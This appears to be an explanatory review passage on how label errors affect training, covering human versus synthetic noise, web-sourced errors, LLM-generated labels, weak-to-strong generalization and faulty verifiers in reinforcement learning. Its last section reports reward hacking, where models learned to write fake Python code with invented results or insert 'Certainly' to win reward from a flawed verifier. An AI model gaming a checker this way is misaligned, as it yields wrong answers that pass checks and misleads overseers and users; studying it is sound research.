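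For each set, they also generated synthetic errors with the same transition matrix. For example, trucks are labelled as automobiles as often as in the human labels, but the mislabelled trucks are chosen at random. The table shows the accuracy of a ResNet-34 network on correct test labels, in per cent. The same network trained on correct labels reached 92.9%.

| Training labels | Wrong labels | Human errors | Synthetic errors |
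|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of three | 9.0 | 87.8 | 92.1 |
| One worker | 17.2 | 85.0 | 91.0 |
| Worst of three | 40.2 | 77.7 | 86.7 |

Human errors reduced accuracy more than twice as much as synthetic ones at every noise level, probably because people mislabel ambiguous or misleading images, so similar images get the same wrong label. Networks also memorised wrong human labels more readily than wrong synthetic ones. To test whether the errors depended on the image, Wei and colleagues divided each class into five clusters of similar images and compared the error patterns across clusters. The patterns differed from the synthetic ones far more than expected by chance (p ≈ 10⁻³⁶).

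The "worst" set exaggerates this dependence because it selects the images that confuse people, but the set with one worker per image also had a gap of 6 points. On CIFAR-100, with 40% wrong labels, the gap was only 1.2 points, about as large as the variation between runs. Some of those labels were not really wrong. For example, in photographs of a man holding a flatfish, the workers chose "man" where the official label is "flatfish".

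A network can still learn to classify accurately when human labelling errors are frequent. DivideMix, which treats examples with suspicious labels as unlabelled, reached 92.6% accuracy on the worst set. It also trains two networks and uses stronger data augmentation, so not all of its improvement over ordinary training comes from how it handles wrong labels.

### When real errors do less harm

Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond Synthetic Noise*, found the opposite for wrongly labelled images from the web. They searched for images by class name, and three to five people checked whether each result matched its label. They then replaced between 5% and 80% of the training images in Mini-ImageNet (100 classes of objects) and Stanford Cars (196 car models) with wrongly labelled results, such as a fly returned for "ladybug". For comparison, they changed the same share of labels in the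 original datasets to random wrong classes.

The table shows percentage accuracy on correctly labelled images at the end of training with 40% wrong labels. The fine-tuned networks had already been trained on ImageNet.

| Data and training | Random errors | Web errors |
|---|---|---|
| Mini-ImageNet, fine-tuned | 61.0 | 74.0 |
| Mini-ImageNet, from scratch | 43.5 | 54.7 |
| Stanford Cars, fine-tuned | 56.8 | 81.4 |
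| Stanford Cars, from scratch | 37.2 | 76.9 |

Jiang and colleagues suggest that web label errors do less harm because the images are related to their labels. A network still learns something about small insects from a fly labelled "ladybug", but not from a hot dog with the same label. Many of the web images also show things that belong to none of the classes. If no test image shows a fly, learning to classify flies as ladybugs doesn't raise the network's test error, but the network would make errors if flies appeared in use, as the learner in the earlier example does with puppies.

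This also explains why the result does not contradict the one for human labels. The workers mislabelled images that did belong to the test classes, so fitting their errors affected similar test images. The comparisons also differ, because Wei and colleagues' synthetic errors confuse the same classes as people do, while Jiang and colleagues' random errors are spread evenly over all classes. Wrong labels on web images might be easier to isolate simply because those images look different from the originals, so Jiang and colleagues repeated the experiment with web images only. Accuracy again varied much less with the noise level than it did for random errors.

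The advantage of web errors depends on when training stops. For fine-tuned networks on Mini-ImageNet, the highest accuracy during training, averaged over all noise levels, was 82.3% with random errors and 81.6% with web errors. Since networks memorise random errors late in training, stopping early avoids most of the damage. With web errors, accuracy fell much less after its peak, and on Stanford Cars it hardly fell at all, so early stopping helped less.

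Methods designed to resist label noise also help less with real errors. Jiang and colleagues' method, MentorMix, raised the highest accuracy on Mini-ImageNet by 16.3 points with 50% random errors but by only 2.4 points with 50% web errors. *NCSAM Noise-Compensated Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Noisy Label Learning* (2026) reports smaller gains on real-world datasets than on synthetic noise, and attributes this to the mixture of error types in real data.

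### Errors made by other models

Models now produce many of the labels used to train other models. *Calibrating Pre-trained Language Classifiers on LLM-generated Noisy Labels via Iterative Refinement* (2025) found that a language model's labelling errors depend on how the classes are related, so they resemble real-world errors more closely than synthetic flips do.

Khan and Misri (2026), in *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*, measured how much such a pattern lowers accuracy. They used 2,818 examples written by a language model to train a model that chooses among named options, such as which department should handle a customer's message. With the original labels, the trained model answered 86.9% of the test questions correctly. Changing 20% of the training labels to random wrong options lowered this by 3.4 points. Changing 20% of them to the option most easily confused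 with the right one lowered it by 7.4 points, nearly as much as the 8.7 points lost with 40% random errors.

Each result comes from a single run, and the gap between the two kinds of error may be overestimated because Khan and Misri used the test questions to find out which options the model confuses. The wrong labels for each option were both consistent and plausible, and the experiment does not separate these two possible causes of the gap. A control that gave each option one fixed, randomly chosen wrong label would have done so.

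When label errors are consistent with one another, methods that look for suspicious labels can fail. In *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions*, Islam, Kristiadi and Milani (2026) degraded CIFAR-10 images, for example with blur or pixel noise, and had a group of four classifiers label them. They compared these labels with an existing set that imperfect classifiers had produced from the original images. In both sets the errors depend on the input, and about 48% and 49% of the labels are wrong. All networks in this comparison trained on the original images.

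| Training method | Errors of imperfect classifiers | Errors from pixel noise |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 63.3 | 60.6 |
| Co-Teaching | 65.8 | 44.9 |
| DivideMix | 57.8 | 45.8 |

Co-Teaching trains two networks, and each selects its lowest-loss examples for the other to train on. This works if correct labels are easier to fit than wrong ones. But the pixel noise had led the classifiers to call many different images "frog", and only 24% of the images with that label showed frogs. Islam and colleagues conclude that such concentrated errors can be easier to fit than correct labels, so Co-Teaching keeps wrong labels and discards right ones. At error rates of about 10% and 20%, the methods performed similarly on both kinds of error.

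### Strong models with weaker supervisors

A weak model's errors are systematic because its answers depend on the input. A stronger model trained on those answers could learn to reproduce them exactly, errors included. Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI tested this in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023). They trained a small language model on correct labels, had it label new examples, and trained a larger model, the student, on those labels. They then calculated the student's gain in accuracy over the small model as a fraction of the gain achieved by a large model trained on correct labels. If the small model scores 60%, the student 75%, and the large model trained on correct labels 90%, the fraction is one half.

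When a GPT-2-level model supervised GPT-4 on language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the performance gap between the two models. Adding a loss term that encouraged GPT-4 to make confident predictions, even when they contradicted its supervisor, raised this to nearly 80%. GPT-4 did not simply copy its supervisor, probably because pre-training had already given it features that fit the correct answers better than they fit the supervisor's mistakes.

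The student still copied some of the supervisor's mistakes. A student that is always right agrees with a supervisor that is 80% accurate on 80% of examples, so higher agreement means that the student shares some of the supervisor's errors. If the student is right on 95% of the examples that the supervisor gets right, repeats 60% of the supervisor's errors and corrects the rest, the student's accuracy is 84% and its agreement with the supervisor is 88%. Burns and colleagues often found agreement above the supervisor's accuracy. Larger students repeated fewer of the errors, although they had more capacity to learn them, and the additional loss term reduced the copying further.

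### Errors that a model can seek out

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the verifier, which is the program or model that checks the answers, can also make mistakes. The model being trained learns from its own answers, so it can learn to produce the kind of answer that the verifier misjudges.

If the verifier errs at random, accepting a share ρ⁺ of wrong answers and rejecting a share ρ⁻ of correct ones, a correct answer receives 1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻ more reward on average than a wrong one. The same factor appears in class-conditional label noise, and learning is possible as long as the factor is positive. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, cites an experiment that reversed the rewards for 40% of questions. A Qwen model still reached 72.0% on a mathematics test, compared with 75.9% without errors. But a Llama model collapsed when the rewards for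 30% of questions were reversed, so the factor alone does not determine the outcome.

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero et al., 2026) introduced random and systematic errors into a verifier that checked decimal sums. Random errors mostly delayed learning. Rejecting correct answers in a particular format also only delayed it, because the models learned to avoid that format. Accepting wrong answers close to the right one did lasting damage. By about the fiftieth step, the verifier was accepting nearly every wrong answer, and the models stopped improving.

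The worst result came from a verifier that accepted any answer containing the word "python". The model learned to write what looked like Python code followed by an invented result. Gupta and Joshi report that 0.6% of its answers were correct by the end of training, compared with 85.6% for training without errors. When the accepted word was "Certainly", the model added it to mostly sound calculations, and its accuracy levelled off at 64.3%. The verifier's error rate at the start of training did not predict these outcomes, since training could collapse even when the verifier wrongly accepted very few answers at first.

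Systematic errors can do less harm than random ones in this setting too. Egashira and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Zhu and Kang in which replacing the reference answers with random ones eliminated the benefit of training, while replacing them with another model's wrong answers only reduced it. Gupta and Joshi describe a study that built its noisy labels from a model's supposedly wrong answers, but 16.4% of those answers turned out to be correct.
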